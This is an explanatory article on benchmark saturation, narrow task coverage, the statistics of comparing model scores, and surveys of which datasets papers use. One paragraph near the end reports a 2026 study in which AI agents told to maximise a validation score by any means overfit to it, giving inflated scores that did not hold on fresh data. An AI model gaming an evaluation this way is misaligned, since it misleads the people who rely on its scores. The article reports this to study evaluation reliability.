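# Benchmark saturation and narrow task coverage in machine-learning evaluation

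## Benchmarks, saturation and task coverage

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or methods. The format spread in the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem that defines what the model must predict, a standard division of the data, a metric, and a public leaderboard.

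The division of the data is the core of it. Model builders may do whatever they like with the training set, the items from which the model learns. They then run the finished model on the test set, whose items it should not have met before, and compare its answers with the recorded ones. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of test items that the model gets right. The error rate is the remainder. For a model $f$ and $n$ test items $x_i$ with recorded answers $y_i$,

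$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The leaderboard ranks models by this number or one like it.

Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, the score that people get on the same items. This baseline helps readers interpret model scores, but it depends heavily on who the people were and how much practice they had.

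### Digits, thumbnails and photographs

MNIST, from the 1990s, is the simplest of the famous benchmarks. Each item is a grey image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels square, which the model must identify. The dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain that they mixed digits by Census Bureau employees with messier ones by high-school students, and used different writers for the training and test images. Their table of results lists a linear classifier at 12% error in 1998, but the best neural networks of that year were already below 1%, so MNIST left little room for improvement almost from the start. By 2012 the record was 0.23% error, or 23 test images, and Freiesleben and Zezulka put current methods at about 99.87% accuracy. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the best models miss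 only a few pathological images, and researchers widely regard the test as too easy.

CIFAR-10 followed in 2009. It consists of colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Krizhevsky, who made the dataset with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, gives its size as 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same format, with 100 classes of 600 images each. By 2018 there were reports that neural networks had surpassed people at recognising objects. To check, Ho-Phuoc (2018) measured human accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*. Networks of the time did very well on the images, but they generalised much less well than people and had trouble with some images that people found easy.

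Despite this, people kept using CIFAR-10. The essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results. It also partly defends the practice, on the grounds that popular models rank largely the same on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, a far bigger test.

ImageNet is a database of web photographs that appeared in 2009. "The ImageNet benchmark" usually means the yearly challenge that its makers ran from 2010, with about 1.2 million training images and 1,000 classes. Each item is one photograph with one recorded label. The labels can be very specific, and 120 of the classes are dog breeds. The challenge counted an answer as right if the recorded label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the error rate on this measure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

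The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score it allows in practice, and wrong or ambiguous labels often hold it below 100%. On ImageNet, a model allowed a single guess per photograph probably cannot reach perfect accuracy, because roughly a fifth of the photographs plausibly fit more than one label. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, published in 2020, five trained people labelled ImageNet photographs and got between 91.9% and 97.3% right. One of the leading models got 95.5%, better than two of the five people.

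### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE*, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), brought the same contest to text. It combines nine English tasks built on existing datasets. Each item is a sentence or a pair of sentences with a question attached, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, or whether the second sentence follows from the first. The tasks range in size from 634 to 393,000 training examples. Contestants upload their answers to a website, which returns a score for each task and an aggregate score, the plain average of the nine.

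Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated the human baseline for the GLUE benchmark. They gave crowdworkers 20 practice examples per task, collected five answers to each of up to 500 test items, and took the majority vote, which produced a score of 87.1. They call this estimate conservative, with good reason. The language model BERT had 364,000 training examples for the Quora task, compared with the crowdworkers' 20. On the grammar task, linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 4.9 points higher than the crowdworkers.

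The best average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019 and 88.4 by early July 2019, passing the human estimate of 87.1. Yet the leading model beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. GLUE also includes a diagnostic set, which experts wrote to isolate particular features of language and which does not count towards the average. One pair of sentences tests negation: if nobody has considered the timing of a meeting, then nobody has set it, but the reverse does not follow. On this set the models scored 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people, on a scale where 0 means uninformed guessing. On some features the models scored at or below chance.

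That is a failure mode, a recurring error on an identifiable kind of input or task. The GLUE average alone would not have shown it.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded in May 2019 with *SuperGLUE*, a harder successor to GLUE. They kept the two hardest GLUE tasks, asked other researchers to propose more, and received about thirty proposals. They dropped tasks that BERT already did well or that people could not do without long training, which left eight in all. GLUE had only sentences and sentence pairs to classify, while SuperGLUE added coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to) and questions about whole paragraphs. In one task, the model reads that someone's body cast a shadow over the grass and must choose whether the cause was the rising sun or the cutting of the grass. People averaged 89.8 and the best model the team trained averaged 71.5, a gap the team expected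 to be hard to close.

People's lead on the SuperGLUE benchmark lasted about nineteen months. On 29 December 2020 Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9, just above the human score of 89.8, and by 6 January 2021 a combination of several DeBERTa models had reached 90.3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that this was a win on average and not on every task. The scores in *DeBERTa* (2020) support this, with the 90.3 system ahead of people on three tasks and behind on five. Most of its advantage came from MultiRC, a reading test. On the average of the other seven tasks, people were ahead by about 0.7 points.

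The human scores in that comparison are also questionable. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that such baselines are unreliable and points out that SuperGLUE's come from several different teams. The human score for MultiRC was borrowed from another team and covers only a subset of the items used to test the models. So the claim that a machine had surpassed people at language understanding depended in large part on this one task.

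### Two separate problems

A benchmark is saturated when top models score near its ceiling and researchers can no longer reliably tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both conditions. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again if a new kind of model scores clearly higher than the others, whereas a saturated benchmark leaves little room for higher scores.

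Models can pass the human baseline without saturating a benchmark. If two models both outperform people but their scores still differ clearly, the benchmark can still distinguish between them. The two events are easily confused, as happened with GLUE in the summer of 2019, when its creators retired it as a yardstick after models had overtaken a conservative estimate of human performance.

Task coverage is the range of task types, data types and domains on which researchers test a method. Coverage is narrow when whole types of task are missing. A paper that tests its method only on image classification covers a single task, even if it uses MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, because in all four the model assigns one label to each image. A benchmark suite can also look broader than it is. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE and SuperGLUE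 became general markers of progress in language technology, though both consist of a limited set of tasks in English.

Saturation and narrow task coverage can occur separately. ImageNet in 2012 was narrow but far from saturated. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom, beat its rivals that year by about ten percentage points, so the test separated models very well. It did not measure how the same method would perform on text or speech. SuperGLUE was saturated in January 2021 even though its eight tasks ranged from causal reasoning to word meanings. The top three entries in the *DeBERTa* results were within one point of each other.

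Saturation and narrow task coverage need different remedies. Harder items of the same kind can make a benchmark better at separating models, but they don't cover any new tasks. Adding new kinds of task widens coverage but does little to separate models if the new tasks are easy.

Saturation can mean that models have mastered a task, provided that the test is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Akhtar and colleagues therefore treat saturation as neutral, and as a problem only where it does not reflect mastery. MNIST is a fair case of mastery if the task is defined narrowly as reading single, centred digits by the kinds of writer in the collection. Even a change of writer used to affect accuracy greatly. Before MNIST mixed its two sources, systems trained on the Census employees' digits had error rates under 1% on similar digits and around 10% on the students'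 digits.

A model can also score high because its training data contained test items or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. MNIST and ImageNet had standard training sets that anyone could inspect, but large language models learn from huge scrapes of the web, and outsiders usually cannot tell what was in them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares the situation to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed for the test. Contamination can raise several models to the maximum score, so that they appear to have mastered the task, or it can rank one model above a better one.

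### Language-model benchmarks at the end of 2026

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Their index measures how closely the top five models' scores cluster, so some of the 29 may be stagnant in the stricter sense. The best-known benchmarks have changed since the study.

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects that was the standard measure for years, is saturated. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, reported in November that nearly all leading models score above 88% on it and that the differences between them are often within statistical noise. MMLU-Pro, a harder revision with ten answer choices instead of four, is nearly saturated too, and the top two models on its leaderboard scored 89.6% and 89.5%. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, is well behind Anthropic's newest models,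 so the leaderboard may understate what current systems can do.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, looks saturated or very nearly so. The three leading models were within 0.7 points of each other in April 2026, and by September the best reported scores were around 95.3%, compared with an average of about 65% for human experts. Voss still treats it as a credible standard for scientific reasoning, but these scores suggest it is no longer a good way to rank the leading models. Developers have turned to harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and tests of practical software work. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, one of the software tests, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

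## How a high score can hide a failure: the statistics

Suppose two image classifiers, A and B, are tested on 10,000 images, the size of the MNIST test set. A scores 99.2% (80 errors) and B scores 99.4% (60 errors). A paper would normally print B's score in bold as the new record. Yet B may be no better than A, may fail on every image of some kind, and may be useless on a related task. Simple arithmetic shows how this is possible, and only part of that arithmetic depends on the benchmark being saturated.

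### Resolution

A test set is a sample, and a different 10,000 digits from the same source would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this sampling noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for language models, and they hold for any test that marks answers right or wrong. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right,

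$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This comes to 0.089 percentage points for A and 0.077 for B. If the models had taken separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them would be

$$\sqrt{0.089^2 + 0.077^2} \approx 0.118 \text{ points}.$$

B's lead of 0.2 points is then about 1.7 standard errors, which is less than the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. They use 1.96 because two equally good models would differ by more than that only one time in twenty.

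A and B took the same test, though, so a researcher can compare them item by item. Items that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't help to decide which is better. What matters is the number of items that only A got wrong, $b$, and the number that only B got wrong, $c$. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers, uses

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Here $b-c$ is always 20. If A and B have no errors in common, then $b=80$, $c=60$ and $z$ is 1.7, as before. If they share 50 errors, then $b=30$, $c=10$ and $z$ is 3.2. So the same two scores can be weak or strong evidence for B, depending on how many errors the models share. Miller recommends the paired version wherever possible, since even unrelated models tend to find the same questions hard.

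Saturation makes it harder to tell models apart because, near the ceiling, the possible gains shrink faster than the standard error (which would be 0.5 points at 50% accuracy). B made a quarter fewer errors than A. If A had been wrong on 20% of the items and B on 15%, also a quarter fewer, the lead would have been more than nine standard errors instead of 1.7. Small test sets also make models hard to tell apart, even without saturation. HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has 164 problems, so a model that solves 85% of them has a standard error of 2.8 points.

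The same limit applies to losses in accuracy. If an engineer prunes a network, removing some of its weights to make it smaller, and its accuracy falls from 99.3% to 99.2%, the drop is 0.8 standard errors on the unpaired calculation, too small to distinguish from chance. This result doesn't show that pruning left accuracy unchanged. *VeriContest* (2026), a programming benchmark with 1,006 problems, reports that a paired test detected no difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at generating proofs, and warns that this does not make the two models equivalent.

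Error bars are also often too small, because the formula assumes independent items. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP was three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

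Leaderboards compare many models at once, and with enough comparisons some gaps will look significant by luck. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) compared the top ten entries on the public leaderboard of a photo-quality contest, using 8,400 items that had played no part in that ranking. Once they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the eighth and ninth entries differed significantly from the first. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concluded that claims that one model beats another need both the paired test and this correction.

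### Averaging

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If a subgroup $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the test, and the model gets a share $a_g$ of it right, then

$$a = \sum_g w_g\, a_g.$$

A subgroup that makes up 0.5% of a 10,000-item test has 50 items. A model that gets all 50 wrong and everything else right scores 99.5%, ahead of both A and B. A model with 50 errors scattered at random gets the same score. Scattered errors are a nuisance, but if the subgroup is crossed sevens, a model that misreads all of them is a serious problem for anyone in a country where people write sevens that way.

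The same formula gives the worst case that a score allows. If overall accuracy is $a$, a subgroup of weight $w$ can have an accuracy as low as

$$1 - \frac{1-a}{w},$$

or zero if this is negative. At 99.5% overall, a subgroup that makes up 5% of the test must have an accuracy of at least 90%, but one that makes up 1% could be at 50%. At 80% overall, a fifth of the test could fail completely. So averaging does not need saturation, and a lower score actually leaves room for larger hidden failures. What saturation probably changes is how people react. At 80%, everyone knows that something is wrong and has a reason to look for it, whereas at 99.5% the remaining errors look like leftovers.

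The mix of cases in the test may also differ from the mix in use. If crossed sevens are 0.5% of the test but 10% of the digits that a post office handles, a model that misreads all of them and nothing else will score 99.5% on the test but be right only 90% of the time at the post office. This difference between the test data and the data a model later processes is called distribution shift.

Reporting a score for each subgroup helps if someone identified the subgroup beforehand and labeled its items. Even then, scores on small subgroups are imprecise. A model that gets 45 of 50 items right has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points on that subgroup. Suites such as SuperGLUE average scores across tasks, which can hide failures just as averaging across subgroups does. On eight equally weighted tasks, a four-point gain on one task outweighs a half-point loss on each of the other seven.

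### Wrong labels

So far the recorded answers have all been correct. Suppose instead that 3% of them are wrong, which is 300 items in 10,000. A perfect model gives the true answer every time, the test marks 300 of those answers as errors, and the model scores 97%. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, a model's score is

$$s = (1-\varepsilon)\,a_c + \varepsilon\, m,$$

where $a_c$ is its accuracy on the correctly labelled items and $m$ is the share of the wrong labels that it reproduces. A perfect model has $a_c = 1$ and $m = 0$. To score above 97%, a model has to reproduce some of the mistakes. A score of 98% requires at least 100 of them, so the model's true accuracy is at most 99%, and yet it beats the perfect model by a point.

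If A and B had taken such a test, A would have had to reproduce at least 220 mistakes to score 99.2%, and B at least 240 to score 99.4%. B's whole lead could therefore come from reproducing 20 more mistakes than A.

Random labelling errors are hard for a model to predict. But if the same people labelled the training and test sets and kept confusing the same two breeds of dog, a model can learn the confusion in training and score higher on the test by repeating it. Contamination has the same effect, since a model that has memorised the test items has also memorised their wrong answers.

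This mechanism matters mostly at or near saturation. Far from the ceiling, random label errors pull all scores towards chance but leave their order mostly intact. With two classes and 3% of the labels flipped at random, a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 9.4. Near the ceiling, a model with a true error rate of 0.6% makes 60 real errors, which are hard to find among 300 false ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, a study of ten common datasets, warns that label errors could mislead people about which models perform best.

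### Failures too rare to appear

B could also have a fault that never came up in the test. If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

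After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. A service that handles a million requests a day could then fail 300 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, a tester would need three million trials without a failure. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, and for 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

Here too the trials have to be independent. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each in ten languages. A perfect score limits the failure rate to 0.12% if every translation counts as a separate trial. If a model that can solve a problem in one language can always solve it in the others, there are only 250 independent trials and the limit is 1.2%.

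The rule covers one kind of failure at a time and doesn't depend on the overall score, so it applies whether or not a benchmark is saturated. If a chatbot never reveals a customer's password in 1,000 test conversations, the upper limit on its leak rate is 0.3%, whether it answers 60% or 100% of its test questions correctly. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups. If a model gets all 50 crossed sevens right, its failure rate on them could still be as high as about 6%.

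*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. The same question applies to benchmarks, because a scoring rule that only compares the final answer with a key will record no other type of failure, however many answers it scores.

### Reusing the test set

The calculations above assume that the test set had no influence on the model. In practice, researchers test a model, look at the score, change something, and test again.

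If they had fixed all their models in advance, this would do little harm. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, implies that with probability $1-\delta$ the scores of $k$ such models all lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of their true accuracies. For 10,000 items and $\delta = 5\%$, this is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. The number of models matters only through its logarithm.

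The bound no longer applies when developers use earlier scores to choose the next model. The scores then leak information about the test items into the models, even if no developer ever sees the items. This leads to adaptive overfitting, in which scores on the reused test set keep rising but accuracy on fresh data from the same source does not.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which someone who knows nothing about the task submits random answers to a yes-or-no test many times. About half of these submissions score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those and makes a final entry by taking their majority vote on each item. Each kept submission is right slightly more often than wrong on this test set, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The false gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of random submissions and $n$ is the number of hidden labels.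 With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, the final entry would score about 61%, although its true accuracy is 50%.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation using data with 10,000 attributes of pure noise and labels chosen by coin flip. The simulated analyst had a training set and a holdout set (another name for a test set) of 10,000 items each, kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and built a simple classifier from 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on fresh data. The score was too high because the analyst used the holdout set both to choose the attributes and to grade the classifier.

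Their remedy is a reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. For each query, it compares the results on the training and holdout sets. If the two agree to within a threshold, it returns only the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. After a fixed number of disagreements, it stops answering. In the noise experiment, with a threshold of four points, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes did carry information, the analyst could still find a good classifier. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of items.

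Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a simpler method designed for leaderboards, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. With a margin of one point there can be at most about 100 improvements, however many people submit, so submitters learn very little about the test set. The largest error on the leaderboard is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which barely grows with the number of submissions $k$. When Blum and Hardt ran their attack against the Ladder, it produced only a small bias.

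Benchmarks seem to have much less adaptive overfitting than one would expect from the theory, given that few have this kind of protection. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the record already behave much like the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that image classifiers tend to make similar predictions, which makes a test set last longer. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having more classes also makes overfitting harder.

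Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had AI agents develop models using a validation set, the items that developers use to compare versions. They then compressed each agent's strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens (word fragments) and gave it to a new agent without access to the validation set. The new agents largely matched the originals, even though a prompt that short can't carry much information about individual validation items. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models did more than 10% better on the validation set than on fresh data. Those gains disappeared when the researchers compressed the agents' strategies.

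In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of breaking the textbook rule against tuning on test data. In each run, they picked the best of 30 settings on the test set. On CIFAR-10, this gained nothing in 48% of runs, because the same settings also scored best on separate validation data. In 20 of 24 pairings of model and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and rankings barely changed. A popular benchmark is reused far more than this over a decade, but *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, also found little severe overfitting across more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle.

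Adaptive overfitting can happen without saturation, since the random-answer attack starts from 50% accuracy. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* notes that high accuracy even makes a test set safer to reuse. But near the ceiling, the top models' scores are so close that a small bias can change their order.

Broader benchmarks may be harder to protect from overfitting. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the Ladder works because only one model at a time can hold the record. If a benchmark covers many tasks and users weight them differently, many more models can be the best at something, and each one reveals more about the test set. The number of test items needed grows with $\log k$ when the number of criteria is fixed, but on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ when the number of criteria grows like $\log k$.

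Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model suites. An attack produced a false winner if its final entry came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones. This happened in 95% of trials when the leaderboard reported task-by-task results, and in 48.5% when it reported only new records on the overall score. These attacks were deliberate, and they leave open how often ordinary development produces false winners.

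### Tasks outside the test

All these formulas concern items from the same source as the test. Miller makes the assumption explicit: the questions are a random draw from a larger population, and the score estimates the model's average over that population. Researchers rarely choose their tasks by drawing lots. If the tested tasks make up a share $\tau$ of the work that a method is meant for, and the method scores $s$ on them, its accuracy over all the work can be anywhere from

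$$\tau s \quad\text{to}\quad \tau s + (1-\tau).$$

If reading digits is 20% of the work and B reads 99.4% of them correctly, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 19.9% to 99.9%. Testing B on ten million more digits would barely narrow this range.

Choosing tasks at random would reduce the uncertainty about untested tasks, but the sample size is then the number of tasks, not the number of items. If a method works on all of $m$ randomly chosen kinds of task, the exact form of the rule of three shows, at 95% confidence, that the share of tasks on which it fails could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/m}$. That is 14% for 20 tasks, 53% for four and 95% for one. A paper that covers only image classification has a sample of one task, which was not chosen at random. Rankings can also depend on which tasks are selected. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), dropping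 a single task changed which model most often came first.

The alternative is to assume that results transfer from one task to another, which requires its own evidence. Some exists for image classification. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible while matching its size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. Absolute accuracies, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets. B's lead over A, if it is real, might therefore well hold on another set of images, but its 99.4% accuracy probably would not. Neither result is evidence about speech or text, and this would be equally true if B had scored 60%.

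## Surveys of which datasets and tasks papers use

Most of the evidence that researchers test their methods on few tasks comes from surveys of the tasks and datasets used in published papers. *Sparsity May Cry* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 100 papers from 2015 to 2022 on sparse networks, which are neural networks with some of their weights set to zero, usually by pruning. Of these papers, 79 used a single task, and in 72 of the 79 that task was image classification. ImageNet appeared in 62 papers, CIFAR-10 in 59, CIFAR-100 in 37, MNIST in 26 and GLUE in 9.

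Liu and colleagues used these numbers to argue for their own harder benchmark, on which the standard pruning methods did badly. How much we can conclude from the numbers depends on how the surveyors chose the papers and what they counted.

### Choosing the papers

A survey needs a sampling frame, which is the list of papers it draws from, and an inclusion rule for deciding which papers on the list belong. *Square One Bias in NLP* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2022) used all 461 papers presented as talks at the 2021 meeting of ACL, the main conference on natural language processing (NLP), which is about as simple as a frame can be. Anyone can rebuild that list, and a share computed from it has no sampling error as a statement about those talks. The other 318 papers the conference accepted may differ.

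*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) covers only papers that introduce a benchmark for language models. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189, a language model screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445. Because the survey draws only on conference proceedings, it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Akhtar and colleagues, by contrast, took some of their benchmarks from developers' own reports.

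No single conference's proceedings contain all the papers on a narrow subject such as pruning. For *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues started from well-known pruning papers and the papers that cited them, then searched the past year's proceedings of five conferences. Finally, they added every other pruning paper that a paper in the collection compared its method with. The collection has 81 papers, two of them classics from the early 1990s and the rest published since 2010. It is not a random sample, but barring oversights, it includes every pruning paper that any paper in it uses for comparison. They needed this to measure how rarely pruning papers compare methods.

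Liu and colleagues call their 100 papers "carefully selected", and the appendix with the counts gives no rule for the selection. If the papers were a random draw from all work on sparse networks, the count of 79 would come with a standard margin of error. For an observed share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, Wilson's formula gives the 95% interval as

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

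With $\hat p = 0.79$ and $n = 100$, this interval runs from about 70% to 86%. It accounts only for random sampling error, but the survey's papers were not chosen at random. Suppose there were 1,000 papers on sparse networks in those years. The survey would then establish only that at least 79 of them tested on one task and at least 21 tested on more, so the true share testing on one task could be anything from 7.9% to 97.9%.

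Those extremes are implausible, but deliberate selection of papers could still bias the figure in either direction. The 79% is too low for the field as a whole if the surveyors favoured influential papers and those papers test more widely than obscure ones, and too high if they favoured papers that illustrated their complaint. The best outside support comes from Blalock and colleagues, who assembled their collection three years earlier and found that nearly all of the papers measured quality by accuracy at image classification. The two collections probably share many papers, so this is only a partial check. Still, most pruning research in this period probably tested on image classification and little else.

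### Papers, datasets and uses

Surveys can count papers, datasets, or uses (one paper testing on one dataset), and the three counts give different answers. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of research on education data, covers 204 papers and 172 datasets, with 286 uses between them. Of the 172 datasets, 116 (67%) came from an earlier publication. The 67% is a share of datasets, not the share of papers that reused one, so a dataset that twenty papers used counts the same as a dataset that one paper used.

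In the sparse-network survey, 82 of the 100 papers tested image classification, alone or with something else. The appendix lists the datasets they used for it:

| Image-classification dataset | Papers | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62 | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59 | 29.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37 | 18.4% |
| MNIST | 26 | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 4 | 2.0% |
| Birds-200, Flowers-102 and EMNIST | 1 each | 0.5% each |

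These add up to 201 uses, or about two and a half datasets per paper, so a single-task paper usually tests on more than one dataset. Counting only datasets would make these evaluations look reasonably thorough, even though each paper covers only one task.

Counting tasks requires deciding where one task ends and another begins. The appendix has fifteen rows for tasks. Face recognition has its own row, while translation, question answering and several other tasks share a single row for language, so it is unclear whether a paper that pruned both a translation model and a question-answering model counts as testing on one task or two. If 79 papers have one task each and the other 21 have at least two, there must be at least 121 pairs of paper and task, but the rows add up to only 118. This could be because Liu and colleagues treated some papers with two language tasks as multi-task papers but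 entered them once in the language row. A discrepancy of three hardly affects the main finding, but it shows why surveyors should publish a coding sheet, the written rules for classifying each paper.

### Measures of concentration

The top-$k$ share, the fraction of all uses that go to the $k$ most popular datasets, is the simplest measure of how much a field relies on a few datasets. In the table above, the top four account for 184 of 201 uses, or 92%. However, the choice of $k$ is arbitrary, and the share would be the same whether the four were equally popular or one of them had nearly all of the 184 uses.

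The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, takes the whole distribution into account. If dataset $i$ has $x_i$ uses and there are $n$ datasets with a mean of $\bar x$ uses, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar x}.$$

The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference in number of uses between two datasets, divided by twice the mean number of uses. It is 0 if all datasets are used equally often and $(n-1)/n$ if one of the $n$ datasets has all the uses. Because this maximum is well below 1 when there are few datasets, researchers often multiply the coefficient by $n/(n-1)$. The nine image-classification datasets in the table have a Gini coefficient of 0.57, or 0.64 after this correction.

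Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, computed the corrected coefficient for machine learning as a whole. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue that volunteers and software maintained, which in June 2021 listed 4,384 datasets and about 60,000 papers that used them. The software could link a paper to a dataset because the dataset's name appeared several times in the text, even if the researchers had only discussed it. Koch and colleagues therefore dropped links where the paper and the dataset shared no task, as well as datasets that only their creators had used. They also excluded the smaller half of the tasks, because the coefficient is unreliable for small samples. This left 26,691 papers and 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets across 133 tasks.

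By 2020 the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60, close to the 0.63 for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with a slower increase in NLP than elsewhere. They found the same trend when they left out some of the data-cleaning steps.

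The corrected figure of 0.64 for sparse networks is therefore ordinary for machine learning. The comparison is loose, though, because it pools eight years of papers and Koch and colleagues cleaned their data differently.

The Gini coefficient can rise even when researchers test on more datasets. If ten datasets are used ten times each, the coefficient is 0. If ten new datasets are then used once each, it rises to 0.41, even though the old datasets are used as much as before. This effect may explain part of the trend, because Koch and colleagues also found that most research communities were creating plenty of new datasets, which were then used less than datasets borrowed from other tasks. In more than half of the tasks, researchers used a dataset built for another task at least 57.8% of the time. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers tested on a dataset designed for that task.

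The coefficient measures how heavily researchers rely on particular datasets. Heavy reliance is a reason to worry about overfitting to those datasets and about the flaws they contain. The coefficient doesn't measure task coverage, which needs a separate count. If researchers divided their attention equally among ten image-classification datasets, the coefficient would be 0, its minimum, but they would still be testing only one task.

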